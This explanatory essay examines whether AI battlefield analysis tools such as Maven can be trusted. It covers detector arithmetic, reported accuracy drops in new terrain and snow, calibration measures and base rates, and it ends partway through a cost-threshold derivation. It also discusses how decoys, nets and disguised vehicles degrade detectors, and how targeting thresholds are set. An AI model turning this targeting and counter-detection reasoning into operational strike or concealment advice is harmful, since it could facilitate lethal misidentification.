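# Can AI-based battlefield analysis and strategy recommendation be trusted under military uncertainty?

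## What these systems do and why war is uncertain

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives information, predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces have long used such aids, including weather models, missile-flight models and simulations of whole campaigns. Many of the newer systems use machine learning, and they have spread quickly. Maven, the largest American one, grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

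Advisory software differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. They think policymakers have neglected such software because a person still makes the decision. How much that person adds depends on whether they can tell good advice from bad.

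### From sensor to commander

A machine-learning model is a program built from examples rather than hand-written rules. Engineers supply many examples, called the training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples. For a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, the training data are photographs in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled its type. Maven began with this kind of labelling, and by December 2017 people had labelled about 150,000 images for it.

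An invented example shows how such models work together. A drone films a wood on the enemy's side of a river at dusk. The video is raw data, a grid of brightness values recorded many times a second, with a time and position attached. A detection model processes the frames, draws a box around a shape under the trees and labels it "self-propelled gun" with a confidence score of 0.85. The score is meant to measure how certain the label is, but it may not match how often such labels are right.

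Analysts usually see only the detections that score above some cutoff. The gun appears on the screen if the cutoff is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9. If the shape is really a tractor, the box is a false positive (a flag on something that is not there). If the model misses a second gun, that is a false negative. Unless the model separates guns from tractors perfectly, lowering the cutoff to find more guns also flags more tractors.

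The next step is fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate or picture. An hour earlier, a receiver picked up a radio of the kind that artillery units use, two kilometres to the north, and a radar satellite recorded fresh vehicle tracks that morning. The fusion software has to determine whether these reports concern one gun or three, and it puts that many symbols on the map. Ranking software then places the gun fourth on a list of possible targets because its shells can reach a bridge that friendly troops need. A predictive model estimates a 60% chance that the gun will fire on the bridge before midnight.

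Planning software turns this into courses of action, which are candidate plans that specify which forces do what, where, when and in what order. In one, a rocket battery fires at 22:00, after a second drone has confirmed the position. In another, engineers move the crossing three kilometres downstream. A large language model, which is trained on text to produce text, may draft the plans or write the summary that the commander reads. The commander then chooses to fire, move the crossing, wait, or ask for another look at the wood.

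Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so a mistake at one stage can cause mistakes in later ones. Suppose that detection, fusion, ranking, prediction and planning are each right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. All five would then be right in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a later stage sometimes exposes an earlier mistake (the radio intercept might show that the "gun" is a tractor). A plan on a screen can look equally finished whether the detection it relies on scored 0.95 or 0.71.

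Commercial products combine these stages in different ways. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed a sample of mostly American systems and sorted their proposed uses into situational awareness (such as mapping enemy forces), planning and execution (such as pairing weapons with targets), and prediction (such as estimating a plan's chance of success). They found that vendors often sell all three in one product.

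### The fog of war

Soldiers call the commander's predicament the "fog of war", which Probasco and colleagues describe as an information burden that is incomplete, confusing, complex and continually changing. A commander has to track the numbers, condition, location and supplies of both friendly and enemy units, while allowing for terrain, weather, delay and politics. Probasco and colleagues cite the American general Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide, but is likely to decide too late if he waits for more than 70%.

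Some of this uncertainty is chance, which no amount of data removes. Probasco and colleagues use a fair coin to explain it. Someone who flips it many times becomes very sure that heads comes up half the time, but knows no more than before about how the next flip will land. If an event has probability *p* and an analyst estimates *p* from *n* past cases, the typical error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the coin, that error is 5 percentage points after 100 flips and half a point after 10,000, while the chance of heads on the next flip remains 50%.

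A crew that fires ten artillery shells with identical settings will see them scatter, because wind, propellant and barrel differ a little from shot to shot. The crew can estimate the size of the scatter from a long firing record, but it still cannot predict whether the next shell will hit a bridge. Better wind measurements would reduce the scatter somewhat, so how much of the uncertainty is chance rather than ignorance depends on what a force can measure in time. Predicting which road an enemy commander will take is similarly difficult before the commander has decided, because there is no decision to intercept.

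Ignorance is different because more data could reduce it. If a staff does not know whether a ford will bear forty-tonne vehicles, a patrol can go and find out. Similarly, more pictures would help a detection model trained on only a dozen images of a rare missile launcher. In war, however, such examples are often unavailable. Probasco and colleagues contrast forecasting the weather with forecasting uprisings. Weather forecasting has enormous quantities of measurements and well-understood physics behind it, yet is reliable only about a week ahead. For uprisings, there are at most hundreds of past cases. The researchers judge AI-based systems less valuable than traditional intelligence analysis where observations are too few, since an analyst can reason from the context of the particular case.

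An enemy also creates uncertainty on purpose, by hiding and lying. The gun in the wood could be a decoy made of timber and canvas, with a heater inside, a radio operator transmitting nearby and tracks that a truck laid down overnight. The camera, the receiver and the radar satellite would all indicate a real gun because the enemy had planted evidence for each. Forty more frames of video would raise confidence in a false conclusion. Past performance is a poor guide here too, because an enemy who learns which signs the software relies on can hide or fake them.

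What a commander should do next depends on the source of the uncertainty. If it is chance, the sensible response is a plan that works under either outcome. If it is ignorance, the sensible response is to collect more information, if there is time. If it is deception, collecting more helps only if the information comes through a channel the enemy doesn't control, such as a patrol that walks up to the gun. A figure of 60% on a screen does not show which of these sources caused the uncertainty.

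Officials have sometimes hoped for much more than this from AI. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement about AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment", and respond that nobody can eliminate uncertainty in most real settings. Processing more data faster can reduce ignorance, but it doesn't reduce the role of chance, and it gives an enemy more sensors to deceive.

### What armed forces have fielded

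Project Maven is the best-documented case. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was being collected faster than analysts could watch it. Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which became the programme's platform. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a syndicated Reuters report, describes the current system as command-and-control software that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, sensors and intelligence reports and identifies possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

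In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year agreement worth up to $480 million to expand access to Maven. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the agreement would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

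On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record" by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* explains that the part of Project Maven that analyses imagery, under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had already become a program of record in 2023. Feinberg's order concerned the Palantir platform and moved its oversight from that agency to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Harper's article of 22 September still described the change as an instruction with a deadline, so the March memo establishes only when the decision was made.

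A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the key question was whether Maven would remain a tool for sharing information and a common picture or become one that units use to command forces and conduct targeting directly, which the official called "two fundamentally different things". The platform's uses are already widening. The Marine Corps bought its first licence in August 2025, for selected commands on the military's secret network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opens the system to every Marine command, including reserves, on any network it runs on, and that about 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. Marine units also file their operational situation reports through an application inside Maven. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, lists logistics,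 readiness and budgeting as further functions, and the Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

These figures measure demand, not whether the output is right. The best-known claim for Maven is about labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Published accuracy figures for Maven are much scarcer.

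NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, six months after stating the requirement. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, lists the system's purposes as intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and faster decisions, and includes large language models among its tools. According to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system met all the requirements of NATO's operational command in June 2026, after a year of tests that included exercises, and NATO's accreditation board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. That clearance concerns security and doesn't show that the system can correctly identify objects such as trucks.

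The public record is thinner elsewhere. According to press reports cited by Probasco and colleagues, Israel has used targeting aids called Lavender and Gospel, and checked individual outputs less after October 2023 than before. *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), from the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN, reports that Palantir's system is in active use in Ukraine. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) also lists Ukraine among the wars in which forces have used AI in real operations.

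China's military has asked developers for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and a Chinese firm, StarSee, markets a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". Chinese officers also study the US military's Maven system. In October 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper published an assessment, 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), which credits Maven with cutting the time from detection to strike to minutes. It also asserts that Maven's recognition accuracy drops markedly under heavy jamming, in cities, and against camouflage and deception. The assessment says that tests and use of the system exposed these weaknesses, but it identifies no particular test and was written for a rival's army. However, the conditions it lists are those in which an enemy is working hardest to mislead a sensor.

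### What it means to trust such a system

Trust in a decision-support system is warranted when a person's reliance on it matches its measured reliability for a stated task. An officer trusts a model too much by acting on every detection when it is wrong a third of the time, and too little by ignoring it when it is right 95% of the time.

Suppose testers fly a drone over open desert and find that 92 of every 100 vehicles the model labels as tanks are tanks. That justifies sending a second drone to check whatever it flags, since a mistake wastes only twenty minutes. It does not by itself justify firing, because eight of every hundred strikes would hit something else. The model is equally reliable in both cases, but how much people should rely on it differs, so the definition of its task has to include how someone will use the answer.

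A description of the task also has to include the conditions. Probasco and colleagues note that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. Engineers call this gap between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. The desert figure of 92 in 100 is therefore little evidence of how well a system would perform in a wood at dusk, and no evidence of whether it could find tanks under nets.

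Tasks also differ in whether anyone can measure reliability. Software that works out what a sniper can see from a rooftop relies on geometry, and a soldier can climb up and check. Testers can count a detection model's hits and misses if they know what was actually on the ground. Forecasts of enemy action can be checked against what happens, but there are few of them, and each concerns a different situation. Plans are harder still to evaluate, because a commander carries out only one and never observes how the others would have gone. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 literature review by Minguela-Castro and colleagues, which showed that few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated unless they were based on physics.

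Whether commanders can trust AI-based analysis depends on the task, even within a single product. Probasco and colleagues recommend that armed forces confine each system to a defined set of tasks it has been tested on. They worry most about language-model products that vendors present as all-purpose assistants, able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence and draft plans through one chat window. Maven's growth raises the same problem. A month of correct truck detections is evidence that the system can detect trucks in that month's terrain and weather. An officer needs separate evidence to place the same confidence in a forecast or draft plan on the same screen.

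## Recognising objects in images and sensor data

Ranking, prediction and planning software all depend on a detector first finding the right objects. Armed forces automate detection because they collect far more imagery than people can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. The explainer also distinguishes the detection models, which belong to the wider Maven programme, from the Maven Smart System, which displays their results alongside many other data feeds. The platform marks detections in live drone or satellite video with yellow boxes, and a user can confirm or reject each label. Published accuracy figures for "Maven" mostly describe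 the detection models.

### From pixels to boxes

The detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. One frame of high-definition colour video has about two million pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue. The number of pixels covering a target depends on the camera and its height. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre vehicle is about 23 pixels long. At one metre per pixel, the vehicle is seven pixels long, and the image is too coarse to show a gun barrel.

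Most modern detectors are neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a common design, the first layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the software multiplies the pixel values by the filter's numbers and adds the results. One filter gives a large total where a dark area meets a light one, and another where a line runs diagonally. Later layers do the same arithmetic on earlier layers' totals, so they can detect combinations of edges, such as a row of wheels or the outline of a turret.

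Training sets the filters' numbers. The software measures how far the network's boxes are from the ones people drew, changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

For each of many positions in the image, the finished network produces four numbers that define a box (two for its centre, plus a width and a height) and a score for each category, such as "tank" or "truck". One vehicle usually produces several overlapping boxes. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how far two boxes coincide:

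overlap = area covered by both boxes ÷ area covered by at least one of them

The software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box with the same label that overlaps it by more than a set amount, often 0.5. When vehicles are parked close together, it may delete the box around a second tank.

Finally, the software shows an alert for every remaining box whose score reaches the threshold. In Maven's first deployment, a separate Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur then worked out the object's map coordinates, a task analysts had done by hand.

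A detector of this kind can only use the categories it was trained on. If an object fits none of them, the detector either produces no alert or assigns the category the pixels most resemble. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models tested in Somalia in 2017 labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that a year later in Afghanistan the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. The detector could use only patterns of pixels, so it couldn't rule out the bus as an analyst would, by knowing that buses don't fly.

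### Precision, recall and the threshold

To grade a detector, testers need images for which they already know what was on the ground. A box counts as a true positive (TP) if it has the right label and overlaps a real object closely enough. A box with no such object is a false positive (FP), and a real object with no box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios summarise the counts:

precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

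recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector finds. The table shows how, for an invented detector searching an area with 50 tanks, both might change with the threshold.

| Threshold | Tanks found | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 7 | 83% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 43 | 50% | 86% |
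| 0.3 | 47 | 188 | 20% | 94% |

Lowering the threshold can't reduce recall, because every earlier alert stays on the screen, but it usually reduces precision, because boxes with low scores are more often mistakes. The best setting depends on what the staff will do with the alerts. If they are looking for a missile launcher that could hit a crowded port, they may want the 0.3 setting, provided they have enough analysts to check 235 boxes. If they have only two analysts and ten minutes, 0.7 would be better.

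News reports usually give a single figure for "accuracy", which could be either ratio. At a threshold of 0.5, someone could correctly describe the invented detector as either 86% or 50% accurate.

Neither ratio shows how many false alerts a staff must handle across a large area. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would give 1,000 false alerts. If the area held 50 real vehicles and the detector found them all, precision would be 50 ÷ 1,050, or just under 5%. The review doesn't give the number of correct detections, so Maven's actual precision could have been higher or lower.

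### Maven's published accuracy

The earliest figures come from a trial at the end of 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reported that the software correctly identified objects in video from a small ScanEagle drone about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80% after just over a week. The objects were people, cars and types of building, so these figures don't measure how well the software recognises tanks or missile launchers.

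The team had changed the software six times in about eight days. It had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but the trial site looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said a new location might have, for example, more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals, which was why the first five days of a deployment mattered so much for refining the software. The 80% score is therefore for models that engineers had just adjusted to one location.

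*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, gives a less flattering account of the same period. Special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. They later got some value from it with a contractor's help. During one live raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

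Manson's figure and the official 60% and 80% could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. If the official figures were the share of objects that received the right label, they would be close to recall. Manson's figure measures the share of detections that were right, which is precision. The invented detector has 86% recall and 50% precision at one setting, so such a gap is possible. The two accounts may also describe different weeks. Government Executive didn't define "correctly", so the published information isn't enough to settle the question.

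A second set of figures comes from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that reporting, states that Maven identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. A syndicated news report on Nordot, which also credits Bloomberg, gives the figures for the narrower task of identifying a tank. It states that soldiers were correct 84% of the time and Maven closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) repeats the 60% and 30% figures, also for a tank.

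These three accounts appear to share one set of measurements, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. They also leave out how many images the testers used, how long the analysts had to look, and whether anyone counted false alerts. It also matters whether the task was to recognise "objects" or "a tank", since telling a tank from other tracked vehicles is harder than noticing a vehicle.

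The comparison with people also leaves out speed. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. Maven detected the man in less than a second when the team later ran it on the same video. Suppose analysts recognise 84% of the tanks in the images they check but have time for only a tenth of the images, with tanks spread evenly among them. They would find 8.4% of the tanks, while software with 60% recall that checked every image would find 60%. Analysts would still need time to check the software's false alerts.

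Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that Maven's developers struggled to say whether their models were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software could search areas that no analyst could cover and pass what it found to a person to check. That is a good argument for using a detector to decide where analysts should look, but a much weaker one for accepting its labels unchecked.

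Publications from 2026 describe further failures and repairs but give no newer overall score. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, but its evidence concerns speed, staffing and features. Detection models may well have improved a great deal since then, so the 60% figure is too old to judge today's models by, and nobody has published a replacement.

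### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

During training, a network learns any pattern that helps it match the labelled examples, including patterns in the background. If nearly every truck in the training images stands on pale sand, the filters will depend partly on the contrast between truck and sand. Against dark forest, that contrast disappears and the truck's score drops, possibly below the threshold for an alert. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed trucks but also produce more false alerts.

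Maven's move from Afghanistan to the Philippines fits this explanation. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate was 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dry, dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were also different, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

Season can matter as much as region. Snow covers edges, hides tracks and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, which may be why the reported figure for tanks fell from 60% to 30%. In Ukraine in February 2022, snow coincided with a landscape that was new to the models and Russian tanks that they couldn't recognise, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

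The models also couldn't pick out tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no use for judging whether a strike had worked. A staff that counts wrecks as working tanks will overestimate the enemy and may fire at the same vehicle twice.

A new sensor can cause a similar drop even when the type of target stays the same. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a test of an experimental target-recognition program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and it was right only about 25% of the time. Its confidence stayed at 90%, so users could not have detected the failure from its scores. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the test can't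 show which change reduced accuracy the most.

Engineers call such systems brittle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explained in the same article that brittleness comes from training data with too much from one viewpoint and too little from others. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but armed forces can't easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles.

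Manson told The Wire China that some feeds used to detect ships come from vessels with only one camera, so a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking. A vessel with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

Most of these figures come from interviews and officials' remarks rather than published experiments, and it is often unclear what a "success rate" counted. The exact size of each drop is therefore doubtful, but there is much less doubt that large drops happen, since the reports cover different places, targets and sensors. Civilian models fail in the same way. Probasco and colleagues note that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

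### When the enemy changes the picture

Unlike snow, an enemy deliberately looks for whatever affects a detector most. Nets, foliage, smoke and buildings lower recall by hiding real equipment, and decoys lower precision by putting false equipment in view. Armed forces can also alter a vehicle's outline with covers or added panels, or carry weapons in vehicles that look civilian, so that the detector gives the wrong label or none.

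Suppose a detector finds 32 of 40 real tanks and raises 8 false alerts, so its precision and recall are both 80%. The enemy sets out 40 decoys, and the detector flags 30 of them. It still finds 32 tanks, so recall stays at 80%, but only 32 of its 70 alerts are now correct, so precision falls to 46%. A staff that fired a missile at every alert would fire more than half of them at decoys and other false targets.

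Changing the threshold won't necessarily help. A good enough decoy scores as highly as a real tank, so any threshold that removes one will also remove the other. The staff then needs evidence from outside the picture, such as heat from an engine or a report from someone nearby.

Disguising military transport as civilian traffic creates a worse problem. If an enemy moves rockets in ordinary lorries, engineers can retrain the model to flag those lorries. The model will then find more of the rocket carriers, but it will also flag more civilian lorries, such as those carrying food.

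An adaptive enemy also makes an old test score misleading, because the score depends on how often the enemy was hiding when the test images were taken. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers, 80 in the open and 20 under nets, and a detector finds 90% of those in the open and 40% of those under nets. On the first search, it finds 72 in the open and 8 under nets, or 80% of the total.

Now suppose that strikes destroy all 80. Of the 20 survivors, 8 are in the open and 12 are under nets. If the detector's rates stay the same, a second search will find about 12 of them, or 60%. Recall is lower, even though the model is no worse, because most of the easy targets are gone. Once the surviving crews notice which launchers were hit and put every remaining one under a net, recall falls to 40%.

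The true figure would probably be even lower, because a launcher that the first search missed is likely to be among the better hidden. Testing on more prewar images would estimate the original 80% more precisely, but it would not show what the crews did next.

Rare weapons are especially difficult to recognise. Probasco and colleagues point out that an adversary works hardest to conceal its most valuable capabilities, which are often rare to begin with. Engineers therefore tend to have the fewest training images of the weapons that commanders most want to find.

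### Retraining and other sensors

A detector that fails in new conditions can often be repaired, and Maven's defenders have evidence for this. In the 2017 trial, performance rose from about 60% to about 80% after a handful of updates. In Ukraine, the US military collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the models on them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a recorded interview, Bateman and Manson (2026) describe staff calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better models and retraining them overnight.

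Detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% then began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure. By May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine "points of interest" (the locations of possible targets), and on its busiest day it sent 267, according to Kraus. This shows that the staff found the system useful, but not how many of the 267 were right or how many came from the detector without other intelligence.

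The column near Kyiv was also an unusually easy source of training data, because large vehicles stood in a line on a known road and there was little doubt about whose they were. Pictures of single vehicles hidden among trees are harder to collect and label, but they matter more once an enemy has learned to disperse.

Retraining takes a lot of labour. According to *Point, click, destroy*, one model may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and Maven's developers cut more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that the project first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled images inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on them in frustration. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

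Combat data has an advantage over archive footage because it shows the enemy's current equipment and camouflage in current weather. Ukraine has set up a project with Palantir, Brave1 Dataroom, to build AI systems from the data it has gathered since the full-scale invasion. However, an analyst who labels combat video often can't inspect the target up close. If the analyst labels a decoy as a tank, retraining teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

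The training images also cover only objects that someone found. A launcher that every drone missed won't be in the next training set, so a model can keep improving on the available images without getting better at finding well-hidden launchers. Ground patrols, prisoners' accounts and captured sites can supply some of the missing examples.

Since 2023, the United States has tried to collect data on Chinese ships before any war begins, using port cameras, infrared systems, warships and buoys. Developers found that the hard drives on submarine-hunting aircraft were being wiped after each mission, and persuaded the Navy to hand over the recordings. The resulting models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was not "where anyone would want it to be". Peacetime images are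 also limited because a navy may change its ships' appearance and behaviour once fighting starts.

Where real images are scarce, engineers can generate artificial ones. Probasco and colleagues think simulation works best for things whose physics people understand and can test, such as missiles, tanks and ships. Engineers can show a simulated launcher from every angle and in every season, which would help with the kind of change in viewpoint that the Air Force program failed to handle. But the simulated images won't include a cover that the launcher's crew made last week unless someone knows about it.

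*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* notes that radar and infrared sensors can produce images through cloud and other obstructions that block an ordinary camera's view. These sensors also make deception more expensive, because a timber decoy then needs a heater, and perhaps metal to imitate the radar reflection. But each kind of sensor needs its own training data, and an enemy may prepare for all of them.

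The remaining difficulty is time. Manson told The Wire China that retraining in Ukraine took time, and that models suited to the local terrain and the enemy's weapons matter most in the opening days of a war. Probasco and colleagues therefore advise commanders to be ready to adjust how they use a system, or stop using it, when conditions change. A crew can hang a new kind of net over its launcher in an afternoon, but before engineers can train a model to find launchers under such nets, somebody has to find enough of them by other means, photograph them and label the pictures.

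## What a confidence score tells a commander

A staff that can't wait for retraining may get no warning of trouble from a detector's confidence scores. The Air Force program that failed with a new sensor "was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, according to Military Times. Even when a score matches a model's accuracy, using it well takes some arithmetic.

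### Why 0.9 need not mean 90%

A typical recognition network ends by computing a raw total for each category. The software then converts the totals into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

score for a category = exp(its total) ÷ sum of exp(total) over all categories

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the only two labels are tank, with a total of 2.2, and truck, with a total of 0. Since exp(2.2) is about 9 and exp(0) is 1, the score for tank is about 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9. If further training doubled both totals, the score would rise to about 0.99, although the network would still choose the same label. The usual training procedure encourages this increase, because its measure of error keeps falling as the score for a correct label approaches 1. When the network mislabels unfamiliar pictures, its scores for the wrong labels tend to grow as well.

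An object outside the network's categories can also get a confident label, because the formula makes the scores for tank and truck add up to 1 even if the picture shows a combine harvester.

Engineers can often correct inflated scores with temperature scaling, which divides every total by the same number. They choose the number so that the scores fit the results on labelled images the network did not train on. Dividing by 2 would lower the tank's score from 0.9 to 0.75 without changing the label. The correction suits the conditions in those images, so a number chosen on summer images may be wrong in snow.

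### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the detections it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Nobody can check this from a single detection. Calibration alone doesn't make scores useful. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that states 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

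The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table scores eight invented forecasts of whether an enemy battery will fire before midnight.

| Battery | Forecast (*p*) | Fired? | *y* | (*p* − *y*)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Yes | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Yes | 1 | 0.01 |
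| 4 | 0.9 | No | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.2 | No | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.2 | No | 0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.2 | Yes | 1 | 0.64 |

The last column adds up to 1.60, so the Brier score is 1.60 ÷ 8 = 0.20. Lower is better. Perfect forecasts would score 0, and stating 50% every time would score 0.25. Battery 4, the one confident false alarm, accounts for half of the 1.60.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and results more directly. Testers sort the forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Of the four forecasts at 0.9, three came true, a gap of 15 percentage points. Of the four at 0.2, one came true, a gap of 5 points. Each group holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is ½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.10.

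A forecaster can get a perfect ECE without knowing anything about the individual batteries. Half of them fired, so stating 50% for all eight would give an ECE of zero. The Brier score would be worse, at 0.25 instead of 0.20. It also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If the real chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

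The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only if the forecaster states the real chance. The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from the randomness of the outcome, so no forecaster can remove it.

Both measures need many cases. If a model is right 90% of the time about a rare launcher and testers have only 12 images of it, their estimate of its accuracy will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, so they could hardly tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one.

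### Rare targets

Suppose a detector searches a district with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles, which produces 90 true alerts and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900). Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are right, even though the detector sounds accurate.

The 90% figure is the detector's recall. An officer looking at an alert needs the precision, which depends on the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles. With a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

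precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same detector would be much more believable in a place where a fifth of the vehicles were launchers.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alerts | 495 | 400 |
| Chance that an alert is right | 15% | 82% |
| Chance that an unflagged vehicle is a launcher | 0.1% | 2.6% |

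A staff can apply this by using other intelligence to narrow the search, for example to the roads around a missile depot. At the 1% base rate, most of the detector's alerts are wrong, but it is still useful for ruling vehicles out.

A change in base rate can also ruin a model's calibration. Testers often use a set of images with far more launchers than any real district has, so that there are enough to count. Suppose half the vehicles in such a set are launchers, and detections scored at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. For every nine launchers that get that score, one other vehicle gets it too. If other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1 in the real district, 99 of them get that score for every nine launchers, so a score of 0.9 is right in 9 of 108 cases, or about 8%.

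Engineers can correct for this if they know the real base rate. But nobody has a reliable count of the launchers an enemy is hiding, so it makes sense to do the calculation for several plausible base rates. If the answer ranges from 15% to 82%, the staff needs more evidence about the vehicle.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether an 82% chance is enough depends on what the commander plans to do. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a strike on something else, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here leaving a real launcher alone. The expected cost of striking is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × C_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost if

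(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

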